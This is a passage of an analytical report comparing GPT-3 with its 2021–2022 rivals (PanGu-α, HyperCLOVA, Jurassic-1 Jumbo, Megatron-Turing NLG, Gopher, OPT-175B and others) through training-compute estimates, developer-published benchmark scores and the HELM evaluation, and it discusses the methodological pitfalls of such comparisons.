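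DeepMind did not fit the formula to Chinese text, and PanGu-α splits text into tokens by its own scheme, so the formula's predictions are useful only for a rough comparison of the two hypothetical runs. Huawei's measurements are a reason for caution here, because the 207-billion-parameter version predicted held-out web text better than the 13-billion-parameter version, with a perplexity of 15.59 against 17.69.

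### The dispute over HyperCLOVA's largest version

Estimates of the compute used to train HyperCLOVA, the 204-billion-parameter model that Naver announced in May 2021, differ by a factor of about ten. The Akronomicon, an online database of large models, listed 630 petaFLOP/s-days, or 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, without naming a source. Naver's announcement mentioned 560 billion tokens of Korean text. If the model processed all of it once, training took 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which can be cautiously rounded down to about 5 × 10^23.

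The lower figure implies that the model trained on only about 44 billion tokens. That would be strange, because the company trained its 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens for the tests and on 300 billion for the version in HyperCLOVA Studio, its tool for building applications. The higher figure also has a problem, because according to Kim and colleagues, the 560 billion tokens were the whole collection from which they drew training text at random, not the amount of text used in training.

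The hardware doesn't rule out either estimate. At the speed of the 82-billion run, Naver's 1,024 chips would have needed about 10 days for the low estimate and 124 days for the 6.9 × 10^23 estimate. The longer run would have fit into the seven months between the supercomputer's start and the announcement, but it would have taken more than half of that time on a machine also needed for training other models.

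If Naver trained its largest model on 300 billion tokens, as it did the versions in HyperCLOVA Studio, the compute would have been 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a little above GPT-3's, and the run would have taken about 67 days. This is a guess, but it fits how Naver trained its other models better than either published estimate does.

### The lag in compute

The first rival known to have matched GPT-3's compute was DeepMind's Gopher, finished seven months after OpenAI's paper but unpublished for another year.

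Among models that developers announced promptly, the earliest undisputed match is Jurassic-1 Jumbo, 14 months after GPT-3. PanGu-α would shorten this to 10 or 11 months if Huawei had trained it on 258 billion tokens by April 2021, and HyperCLOVA would shorten it to 12 if either of the higher estimates is right. For China alone, excluding PanGu-α delays the earliest match by about six months, to Yuan 1.0 at 16 or 17 months, and Yuan 1.0 matches GPT-3 only by Inspur's own count.

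### What compute misses, and the case for using it

The six-operations rule overstates the training compute of sparse models unless one counts only the active parameters. Ren and colleagues' PanGu-Σ has 1.085 trillion parameters, and Huawei trained it on 329 billion tokens. Counting all of the parameters gives 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times GPT-3's compute. But each token passes through just one expert in each sparse layer, and the rest of the design mostly follows the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. About 13 billion parameters therefore process each token, and the compute is closer to 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of GPT-3's. This figure excludes the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, whose trained parameters were the starting point for PanGu-Σ.

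The rule also leaves out trial runs, crashes and repeated work, all of which a rival has to pay for. Lieber and colleagues mention hardware failures and numerical overflows during a job that took more than 800 chips and many months. PanGu-Σ gives some idea of the scale. Its system reached about 70,000 tokens per second. At that speed, 329 billion tokens would take 54 days, but the training lasted about 100. Estimating its compute from the number of chips and the length of the run would give nearly twice the right answer, even with the right speed per chip.

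The amount of text per token also varies between models. AI21's vocabulary has 256,000 entries, compared with GPT-3's 50,000, and includes whole phrases such as names of organizations. Lieber and colleagues found that it represents the same text in 28% fewer tokens. Jurassic-1 Jumbo and GPT-3 both trained on 300 billion tokens, but at that rate AI21's would cover about 39% more text.

The rule also doesn't account for the quality of the text. A token of spam takes as much compute as a token from an encyclopedia. Huawei collected nearly 80 terabytes of raw data for PanGu-α and kept 1.1 terabytes after removing advertisements, near-duplicates and pages with too little Chinese. To check whether a filter helped, the team trained a small model on a sample of the filtered text and measured its perplexity. Two developers with identical compute could end up with quite different models depending on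 how well they filtered their data.

Finally, the estimates contain mistakes. Careful ones are usually right to within a factor of two, but some are much further off. Ding and Xiao put the training compute of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan at about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) in their text, but at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP in their table, which is 7.5 times less. The larger figure is almost identical to OpenAI's for GPT-3, so Baidu's researchers may have been describing what a run of that size requires, not what their own run used. An error this large is enough to make a model that matched GPT-3's training compute appear to fall far short of it.

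Even so, compute is probably a better single number than parameter count. It reflects both size and data, it allows comparison between models in different languages, and anyone can calculate it from two published figures without access to the model. Large differences in compute also track differences in performance fairly well. For *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You searched benchmark leaderboards to find large models, because the models with the most compute tend to rank highest. A 20% gap, like the one between GPT-3 and Yuan 1.0, is of little use for predicting performance, but a sixfold gap, as there may be for PanGu-α, is hard to dismiss. Governments have also used compute as a coarse measure. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, both set reporting duties for models above a compute threshold.

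Rahman and colleagues counted two models published in 2020 that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, including GPT-3, and more than 40 published in 2023. They estimated that 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. At those prices, a training run as large as GPT-3's would have cost something like a million dollars, which many companies could afford.

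They found 81 such models, and another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had not published enough to tell. This lack of information has become the main obstacle to using compute as evidence. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, more than 30 times GPT-3's compute, and grades each estimate by its precision. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is graded "high-precision" because its parameter count and amount of training data are known. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores and graded the result "low-precision". An estimate made this way can't serve as separate evidence of how capable the model is.

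## Benchmark scores published by the developers

Training compute gives only a rough estimate of how well a model predicts text. Tests are needed to measure what the model can do, and its developers were usually the first to run them. Their scores show that the model matched GPT-3 only if they tested the version they had announced, on tests also used for GPT-3, under similar conditions.

The table covers six models. Five are from the earlier list of GPT-3's larger rivals, and the sixth is OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta published in May 2022 to replicate GPT-3.

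| Model | Largest version with task scores | Language of the tests | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 13 billion (of 207 billion) | Chinese | Smaller Chinese models | No comparison with GPT-3 |
| HyperCLOVA | 82 billion (of 204 billion) | Korean | Fine-tuned models | No comparison with GPT-3 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Full model | English | GPT-3 through OpenAI's API | Same average on ten tests |
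| Megatron-Turing NLG | Full model | English | GPT-3's published scores | Ahead on all eight tests |
| Gopher | Full model | English | Best published score of any language model | Ahead on 100 of 124 tests |
| OPT-175B | Full model | English | Mainly GPT-3's published scores | Level on ten of 16 tests, behind on three |

### PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA

The largest version of PanGu-α for which Zeng and colleagues published task scores has 13 billion parameters. They first compared their 2.6-billion-parameter version with CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 16 Chinese tasks. With a few examples in the prompt, PanGu-α scored higher on 13 tasks according to their table, or 14 according to their text. The 13-billion version then scored about three points higher on average than the 2.6-billion one. On WebQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose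 from 24% to 31%, but on CMNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 51% to 46%.

For the 207-billion version, the paper gives only a perplexity on held-out web text and a set of samples. The perplexity allows a crude guess at task scores. Going from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters cut the loss by 0.09, while task scores rose three points. Going on to 207 billion cut the loss by another 0.13, which at the same rate would add about four points. This guess could be wrong for any single task, since GPT-3's scores on arithmetic addition jumped suddenly with size. Huawei also did not run GPT-3 on the Chinese tests, so there would be no GPT-3 scores to compare the result with.

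The largest version's perplexity of 15.59 is also not comparable with GPT-3's 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, because the two scores come from unrelated texts and perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. A model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions, each of them easier, so its perplexity per token is lower even if it predicts the whole text no better.

In the samples, the model correctly named the capitals of China, the United States, Japan and Australia, but when asked how to train a cat, it recommended finding the cat a good owner and brushing its teeth. Zeng and colleagues judged that people would accept roughly 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories, but conceded that its long answers contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. Their estimate is a much looser check than OpenAI's experiment, in which readers had to tell news articles written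 by GPT-3 from those written by people.

Even the scores for the smaller versions of PanGu-α are less reliable than they look. On CMRC2019, where the model picks the sentence that fills a gap in a passage, the 2.6-billion-parameter version has a zero-shot score of 61.9% in one of Huawei's tables and 68.2% in another. That 6.3-point difference is larger than the 2.3 points gained on the same test by moving to the 13-billion version. IFLYTEK asks the model to sort app descriptions into 119 categories, but to save computing time the team offered only the right category and three random wrong ones. Random guessing would score 25% on this version and under 1% with the full list, so PanGu-α's 80% is not comparable with results on the original test.

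Kim and colleagues tested HyperCLOVA more thoroughly, on six Korean measures and at eight sizes up to 82 billion parameters, but they did not run GPT-3. Their baselines were older models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task.

| Test | Fine-tuned baseline | HyperCLOVA, 13 billion | HyperCLOVA, 82 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (% correct) | 89.7 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
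| Questions about a passage (% exactly correct) | 74.0 | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Sorting news headlines by topic (F1) | 82.6 | 67.9 | 72.7 |
| Judging whether sentences are similar (F1) | 75.9 | 60.0 | 65.1 |
| Translating English to Korean (BLEU) | 40.4 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Translating Korean to English (BLEU) | 40.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |

The F1 score penalizes both false alarms and misses, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. On every row, the 82-billion-parameter version does better than the 13-billion one but worse than the baseline. Kim and colleagues describe the results as the state of the art for few-shot learning in Korean, but list no other developer's few-shot scores beside their own.

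With p-tuning, Naver's models did beat a fine-tuned model. This method leaves the language model unchanged but trains a small set of numbers that go into the prompt. After p-tuning on 150,000 film reviews, the 39-billion-parameter version got 93.0% right, against 91.1% for the best fine-tuned model. The result is useful for Naver's products, but it measures a different ability from the few-shot learning that GPT-3 was known for.

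### Comparing models in different languages

Naver did not give GPT-3 the Korean tests it gave HyperCLOVA. If it had, and HyperCLOVA had won, the result would have been good news for Korean customers but would mostly have reflected the difference in training text. According to Kim and colleagues, Korean made up 97% of the text collected for HyperCLOVA and less than 0.02% of the characters in GPT-3's training text. HyperCLOVA is at a disadvantage in English, which made up only 2% of its text. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why it translated so badly from Korean.

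GPT-3's tokenizer also puts it at a disadvantage in Korean, however much Korean text it was trained on. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, works from bytes, and a Korean character takes up three. Naver's team built a tokenizer that takes Korean word parts into account, then trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same Korean text, changing only the tokenizer. On news headlines, the model with the Korean tokenizer scored 58.7 and the one with a byte-level tokenizer like GPT-3's scored 48.3.

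One way around the problem is to compare each model with fine-tuned models in its own language. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored slightly above an older fine-tuned model and 17 points below the best one. The 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA trailed its baselines on all six measures, by 1.5 points on film reviews and by about ten on headlines. These results suggest that GPT-3 was the stronger few-shot learner, but the evidence is weak because the tasks differ and two of HyperCLOVA's six measures are translation, where the baseline is a model built for that task. This version of HyperCLOVA also had less than half the announced parameters and was trained on half as many tokens as GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 204-billion version had caught up.

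### Jurassic-1 Jumbo

AI21 made the closest comparison with GPT-3 among the early rivals. Lieber and colleagues ran Jurassic-1 Jumbo and GPT-3 on ten English tests, all zero-shot, using OpenAI's API to access GPT-3.

| Test | What it asks for | Questions | GPT-3 (%) | Jurassic-1 Jumbo (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answers to harder school science questions | 1,172 | 50.2 | 48.1 | −2.1 |
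| ARC-Easy | Answers to easier ones | 2,376 | 69.2 | 67.1 | −2.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage | 3,270 | 75.9 | 73.5 | −2.4 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest next step | 10,042 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 0 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 80.1 | 81.4 | +1.3 |
| RACE-high | High-school reading comprehension | 3,498 | 46.2 | 45.9 | −0.3 |
| RACE-middle | Middle-school reading comprehension | 1,436 | 56.0 | 56.6 | +0.6 |
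| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 277 | 57.4 | 62.8 | +5.4 |
| StoryCloze | The right ending for a story | 1,871 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 0 |
| Winogrande | Whom or what a pronoun refers to | 1,267 | 70.1 | 68.9 | −1.2 |
| Average | | | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |

Jurassic-1 beat GPT-3 on three tests, tied on two and lost on five. Their averages match because Jurassic-1 led by 5.4 points on RTE, by far the smallest test. That lead amounts to 15 of 277 questions, and chance alone easily moves a score on that many questions by three points. Without RTE, Jurassic-1 trails by about 0.7 points. If every question counts equally, which gives HellaSwag much more weight than RTE, it trails by about half a point, or some 130 of 27,000 questions. Lieber and colleagues wrote that their models were on a par with GPT-3 or better in all cases. More accurately, the two were very close, and Jurassic-1 was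 slightly behind on half of the tests.

The gaps are also no bigger than the effect of trivial changes to the prompt. AI21 ran four of the tests on Jurassic-1 with six layouts, which combined three styles of label ("Question" and "Answer", the same words in lower case, or "Q" and "A") with one or two line breaks between them. The score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 47.5% to 49.7%, a difference of 2.2 points, which is as large as Jurassic-1's deficit on the test. GPT-3's scores varied in a similar way, so the layout that suits one model best may not suit the other.

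Scores also depend on how the tests are marked. All ten tests are multiple choice, and the model doesn't write an answer. The tester puts the question in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives each answer as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as its choice. On some tests, Brown and colleagues divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, because an answer can score highly just for being a common phrase. The right answer can also be an uncommon phrase, as in their science question about what is most likely to cause a fever, where it is a bacterial population in the bloodstream.

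If the right answer has a probability of one in a billion after the question and one in a trillion after the bare word, dividing the first by the second gives it a score of 1,000. A wrong answer with a probability of two in a billion in both cases scores 1, so the right answer is chosen even though the wrong one is more probable after the question. A rival developer that skips the division, or applies it to different tests, will get different scores from the same model. AI21 had to reconstruct OpenAI's formats from the few examples in the GPT-3 paper.

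Jurassic-1 was clearly better than GPT-3 at predicting text. Lieber and colleagues tested both models on 19 collections of documents and measured the average logarithm of the probability per byte, because the models split text into different tokens. Jurassic-1 averaged −0.488 and GPT-3 −0.564, where closer to zero is better. This means Jurassic-1 gave each byte of the real text a typical probability of 61%, against 57% for GPT-3. Jurassic-1 was ahead on 16 of the 19 collections, with its largest leads on company emails, mathematics problems and computer code. It was behind on philosophy papers, video subtitles and one collection of books.

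Part of that lead probably comes from the choice of text. AI21 took most of the collections from the Pile, a public dataset assembled after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and trained Jurassic-1 on public sources. If those sources included more code and email than GPT-3's, Jurassic-1 would predict code and email better without being better at much else. The zero-shot results are consistent with this explanation, since the two models performed similarly on tasks.

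AI21 made zero-shot tests its main evidence because a few-shot score depends on which examples the tester puts in the prompt. Kim and colleagues ran Naver's film-review test with 12 different sets of 70 examples. Their 760-million-parameter version averaged 77.6% but reached 85.0% with the best set. The 82-billion-parameter version averaged 88.2% and reached 89.2%, so the effect of the choice of examples may be much smaller at the size of GPT-3.

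AI21 barely tested few-shot learning, GPT-3's main selling point. Its only few-shot comparison was between its smaller model, with 7.5 billion parameters, and the version of GPT-3 closest in size. The AI21 model did better on two text-classification tasks because its longer tokens let more examples fit in the prompt. This advantage may well carry over to AI21's larger model, but the company didn't publish a test of that.

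### Which GPT-3 the rivals compared themselves with

OpenAI sold API access under names such as Curie and Davinci without saying which models these were. Lieber and colleagues estimated that Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter model because its scores closely, but not exactly, matched those in OpenAI's paper. They attributed the differences to prompt formats or to slight changes OpenAI had made to the models since the paper.

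Developers could instead copy the scores OpenAI had published. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the paper on Google's FLAN, lists GPT-3 at 63.5% on RTE, six points above AI21's measurement. Microsoft and NVIDIA list OpenAI's scores for five more of the tests AI21 used.

| Test, zero-shot | GPT-3, published by OpenAI | GPT-3, measured by AI21 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|
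| BoolQ | 60.5 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| RACE-high | 45.5 | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 |

GPT-3's published and API scores agree to within a point on four of the six tests, but differ by six points on RTE and 15 on BoolQ. Whether Jurassic-1 or GPT-3 scores higher on BoolQ, RTE and RACE-high depends on which set is used. On BoolQ, for example, Jurassic-1 beats the published score by 13 points but trails the API score by 2.4. Across all six tests, Jurassic-1 leads the published scores by an average of two points and the API scores by half a point. AI21 therefore chose the reference less flattering to Jurassic-1, at least on these tests.

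RTE scores vary with prompt wording in other models too. When Google tested FLAN zero-shot on RTE with several differently worded prompts, its scores averaged 78.3%, with a spread of 7.9 points either way.

Some of the published scores can't be accurate measures of ability. WiC tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so there are only two possible answers and guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's published zero-shot score for GPT-3 is 0%. A model could get every answer wrong only if it could distinguish the two cases, so the 0% almost certainly reflects the way OpenAI ran or scored the test. Microsoft and NVIDIA copied the figure into their comparison, noting that it came from the original paper.

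Meta's researchers ran into the same uncertainty in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), when they ran Davinci through their own setup and could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on MultiRC, a reading test. They concluded that OpenAI had probably run the test differently. Brown and colleagues counted a MultiRC question as correct only if the model had judged all of its possible answers correctly, a rule that is easy to miss.

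On another test, where the model had to say whether a statement was racist or sexist, Zhang and colleagues found Davinci strangely weak. Its F1 score was 0.63 with no examples but only 0.35 with several, while OPT-175B's rose from 0.67 to 0.76. They suggested that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the API that were not part of the original model. They also suggested that OPT had learned to recognize abuse from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training text. That would explain why OPT did well but not why Davinci got worse with examples, so the first explanation seems at least as likely. If it is right, rivals who tested the API were testing a product that differed from the model in the GPT-3 paper.

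### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and NVIDIA compared their 530-billion-parameter model's scores on eight tests with those published for GPT-3. For each test, they used the same number of examples as OpenAI and did not look for a better number.

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | Megatron-Turing, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Megatron-Turing, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
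| RACE-high | 45.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 (whether a sentence follows, with trick questions) | 35.4 | 36.6 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| WiC | 0.0 | 48.6 | 55.3 | 58.5 |

The larger model scores higher in every pair and in the one-shot comparisons. Its lead on the few-shot tests averages 2.9 points. BoolQ and ANLI account for more than half of that, and the lead on the other six tests averages 1.7 points.

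Megatron-Turing NLG's biggest zero-shot leads over GPT-3 are the least reliable. On WiC it leads by 49 points, but its score of 48.6% is no better than guessing. On BoolQ, its lead of nearly 18 points shrinks to about two if one uses AI21's measurement of GPT-3. On most tests it has a steady lead of one to three points, which is believable for a model whose predicted loss under the 2022 scaling formula is only 0.01 lower than GPT-3's.

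Megatron-Turing NLG probably did outscore GPT-3 by a small margin. No single benchmark result would establish this, since prompt layout alone can move a score by two points, but the small differences all favor Megatron-Turing NLG. Microsoft and NVIDIA also removed passages that overlapped with the tests from their training text, splitting about 36,000 documents in the process, so leaked answers are less likely to explain the lead.

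### Gopher

In a much broader comparison, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind collected results for Gopher on 152 tasks and found earlier language-model scores for 124 of them. Gopher beat the best earlier score on 100 of the 124 (81%). The earlier models included GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG, so on those 100 tasks Gopher also beat GPT-3 wherever GPT-3 had a score.

The best-known result is on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from astronomy to clinical medicine. With five examples in the prompt, Gopher got 60.0% right and GPT-3 43.9%. Random guessing gives 25%, and Rae and colleagues put the average for human experts at 89.8%. DeepMind did not test GPT-3 but took its score from the exam's creators.

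A 16-point lead is large, but differences in testing method can produce a gap nearly as wide, as with BoolQ. MMLU averages over 57 subjects, so a quirk in any one subject matters less, but a quirk in the format they all share would not average out.

Prompt format probably did affect DeepMind's results on RACE-high. Gopher scored 71.6% and GPT-3 46.8%, but DeepMind used a different format from OpenAI's. Megatron-Turing NLG, which is nearly twice Gopher's size and was scored OpenAI's way, got only 47.9%. Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter version scored 30.6%, while AI21 measured about 43% for both its own 7.5-billion-parameter model and the GPT-3 version of similar size. Under DeepMind's format, small models seem to do worse than their rivals and the largest one far better. The format may require a skill that only large models have, and GPT-3 may have been able to read better than its score under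 OpenAI's format suggests.

Something similar may happen on MMLU. Ganguli and colleagues point out that Gopher versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, close to the score from guessing, before the jump to 60% at larger sizes. GPT-3 shows a similar but smaller jump. So it is hard to say how much of Gopher's lead comes from greater knowledge and how much from better handling of this type of question, though both would be improvements over GPT-3.

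Gopher's advantage was uneven across subjects. It was largest in reading comprehension, the humanities, science and medicine, and small in mathematics, logic and common sense, where on several tasks Gopher did worse than earlier models. On four common tests in the zero-shot setting it was close to GPT-3's published scores:

| Test, zero-shot | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 70.2 |
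| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 74.5 |

A developer who published only these four rows would have reported a tie. Gopher predicted text better than the best earlier model on 11 of 19 collections, mostly books and articles. Books made up 27% of its training text, compared with 16% of GPT-3's. Gopher did badly on mathematics problems, which Rae and colleagues attributed to how its tokenizer splits numbers.

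Gopher's MMLU score also came sooner than forecasters expected. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. DeepMind published Gopher's score of 60.0% that December, passing the June 2022 forecast six months early. The model had already existed for nine months when the forecasters made their predictions.

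### OPT-175B

Zhang and colleagues built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3, whereas the other developers set out to build a large model and compared it with GPT-3 afterwards. OPT-175B has the same number of parameters and the same 96 layers as GPT-3, and it largely follows OpenAI's published training settings. It was trained on different text, drawn from public collections of web pages, books, news and Reddit threads. The training run took about two months on 992 chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts.

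Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 benchmarks that OpenAI had used, with OpenAI's prompts where they had them. They reported that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three, of which they named only ARC-Challenge and MultiRC. On the other three, BoolQ, the Winograd pronoun test (WSC) and a small inference test (CB), scores for both the OPT and GPT-3 models varied unpredictably with model size. CB has only 56 questions, so each is worth nearly two percentage points.

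Meta's researchers left two tests out of OPT's averages because the results were lopsided. OPT always beat GPT-3 on WiC, where OpenAI's scores looked wrong to the researchers, and lost badly on MultiRC, where they could not reproduce OpenAI's score.

On the other 14 tests, OPT's zero-shot average is about the same as GPT-3's. The paper describes the one-shot and few-shot results inconsistently. According to the main text, the two families perform similarly on average, but according to the chart's caption, OPT lags behind GPT-3. The paper later reports "parity" on the standard tests. A fair reading is that OPT-175B was level with GPT-3 zero-shot and somewhat behind when the prompt contained examples, the setting in which GPT-3 had stood out.

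OPT-175B also differed from GPT-3 in ways that those 16 tests don't measure. It was more likely to continue a prompt with abusive text. On a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with an alternative, it preferred the stereotype 69.5% of the time, against 67.2% for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues attributed both differences to the Reddit text in its training data. They also found that it handled direct instructions poorly and tended to continue them as if they were the start of a conversation. If replication means performing almost the same, OPT-175B replicated GPT-3 more closely on multiple-choice tests than in the text it generated.

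### How much the published scores prove

Most of the small decisions a developer makes in a comparison like this could favor its own model without dishonesty. It can try several prompts on its own model while taking GPT-3's scores from a paper. It can also choose the tests. AI21's ten tests, Microsoft and NVIDIA's eight, and Meta's 16 include no arithmetic, although three-digit addition separated the versions of GPT-3 more sharply than anything else. Almost all of these tests ask the model to choose between given answers. A model could tie with GPT-3 on all of them and still be worse at adding, or at recalling a fact without a list of options.

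Developers also cleaned their training text differently. OpenAI left some test questions in by mistake. DeepMind removed documents resembling tests that existed before November 2020 but warned that others might remain.

These developers also published results that hurt them. AI21 reported the five tests it lost and released its testing code so that others could repeat the work. Meta reported that it had failed to reproduce OpenAI's score. Ordinary noise is therefore a more convincing explanation for the close results than deliberate bias, and noise can hide a real gap as easily as it can create a false one.

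The two measurements of GPT-3 usually agree to within a point but occasionally differ by six or 15 points, which gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. A lead of a point or two therefore means very little on one test, but it is decent evidence when it holds on all eight tests, as with Megatron-Turing NLG. Gopher's result is stronger still because it covers 124 tasks, though they are not all independent, since many are subjects within the same exam. An average that depends on 15 questions, as Jurassic-1's does, is good evidence that two models are close but can't show which is better.

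If the developers' scores are taken at face value, Jurassic-1 Jumbo was the first model to match GPT-3, 14 months after OpenAI's paper, but only on zero-shot tests. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA announced after 16 months, was the first to surpass it. Gopher's scores came out after 18 to 19 months, though its training had ended within seven months of the paper. OPT-175B, the only one of these models meant to copy GPT-3, came out after about two years and scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on few-shot tests.

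Huawei and Naver were the two companies that had announced larger dense models within a year or so, but these papers do not show when either caught up with GPT-3. The papers contain no scores for both the announced model and GPT-3 on the same test.

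## Tests of several models under the same conditions

A single team can fill such gaps by giving every model the same tests in the same way, as researchers at Stanford University did in 2022 with 30 language models from 12 organizations. The models included GPT-3 and five models that people compared with it: Jurassic-1 Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B. BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter model that BigScience, an international research collaboration, released in July 2022. GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters and comes from Tsinghua University.

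### How HELM works

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called HELM. Before HELM, models had published results for an average of 17.9% of its 16 core tests, or about three tests each, even counting later papers by other teams and any method of testing. For example, the original papers on Google's T5 and on a 52-billion-parameter model from the American company Anthropic had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average coverage to 96%, and technical faults with particular models account for the rest.

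HELM calls each test a scenario, meaning a task in a particular domain and language. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering. The others include summarizing news, judging film reviews, detecting abusive comments and ranking passages by relevance to a query. The team measured several things besides accuracy, such as how much a model's answers worsen when the text contains typos.

Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, each with a short generic instruction, five solved examples where they fit, and then the question. They chose the examples at random from each scenario's training set, making sure the most common answers appeared, and used the same five for every question, whereas OpenAI had varied the examples from question to question when it tested GPT-3. They ran each test three times with different examples and used at most 1,000 questions per scenario. Testing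 the 30 models took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 of commercial API use and about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

To rank the models, the team computed a head-to-head win rate. For each scenario, they compared a model's score with every other model's and counted the comparisons it won. The win rate is the share won across all scenarios. Here is a made-up example with three models and two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average score | Comparisons won | Win rate |
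|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| B | 79 | 59 | 69 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| C | 40 | 61 | 50.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

C ranks above B, though its average is 18.5 points lower, because a win by one point counts as much as a win by 39. Counting wins makes sense when the tests use different scales, as HELM's do, but a win rate doesn't measure the size of a gap. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 70% varies by about 1.5 points by chance, so some of the wins are luck.

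A model's win rate also depends on which other models it is compared with. Two of the 30 models are for writing computer code. Among the other 28, the tenth-best would have a win rate of 67% if it beat the 18 weaker models and lost to the nine stronger ones on every test.

### How the models ranked

Ten models won at least 55% of their accuracy comparisons. Liang and colleagues name the top three and describe the order of the rest in less detail, so some ranks below are ranges.

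| Place | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed |
| 2 | Megatron-Turing NLG, version 2 | 530 billion |
| 3 | Anthropic-LM | 52 billion |
| 4–5 | Cohere xlarge (from the Canadian company Cohere) | 52 billion |
| 4–6 | OPT-175B | 175 billion |
| 4–8 | GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion |
| 6–8 | GLM-130B | 130 billion |
| 6–8 | OPT-66B, a smaller version of OPT | 66 billion |
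| 9–10 | BLOOM | 176 billion |
| 9–10 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion |

Megatron-Turing NLG beat GPT-3 in HELM, as it had in its developers' tests. This is the best-supported case of a rival surpassing GPT-3, although HELM tested a later version of Megatron-Turing NLG than the one announced in October 2021.

Jurassic-1 Jumbo ranked below GPT-3 when the prompt included five examples, although AI21 had found the two models tied without examples. The number of examples may explain the difference, since AI21 had hardly tested few-shot learning. But faults in AI21's API also prevented the team from running Jurassic-1 on some scenarios, so its win rate covers fewer tests.

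OPT-175B and GPT-3 were close, which fits Meta's own finding of rough parity. OPT-175B was the most accurate of the models with downloadable weights.

GLM-130B was the only Chinese model in HELM, and it ranked close to GPT-3. It was not scored on some tests, including HellaSwag, because the HELM team could not get the answer probabilities they needed. Relative to the other models, it did better than OPT-175B on text containing errors but was less accurate on clean text. GLM-130B was one of several models that scored 97.5% at sorting research papers for a systematic review, while text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%.

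BLOOM also ranked considerably better on robustness than on accuracy. Its developers had trained it on many languages, and HELM tests only English. YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons, and Liang and colleagues suggest a similar reason.

HELM did not include HyperCLOVA or any of the four larger Chinese models from 2021, so the common tests don't show whether Huawei or Naver had caught up.

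HELM's results also show when other models first improved on GPT-3. Liang and colleagues plotted the best score on each scenario against release dates and found that GPT-3 set a strong baseline on all of them. Further progress often came only with Anthropic's model in December 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had appeared two months earlier. Under the same conditions, rivals therefore took 16 to 18 months to surpass GPT-3, or less if a model missing from HELM did so sooner.

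### Model size and accuracy

Within families of models that share a design and differ only in size, such as OpenAI's and Cohere's, the larger model always had the higher win rate. Across families, Liang and colleagues found that parameter count predicted accuracy poorly. Two of the five most accurate models had about 52 billion parameters, while BLOOM and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with more than three times as many, were at the bottom of the top ten.

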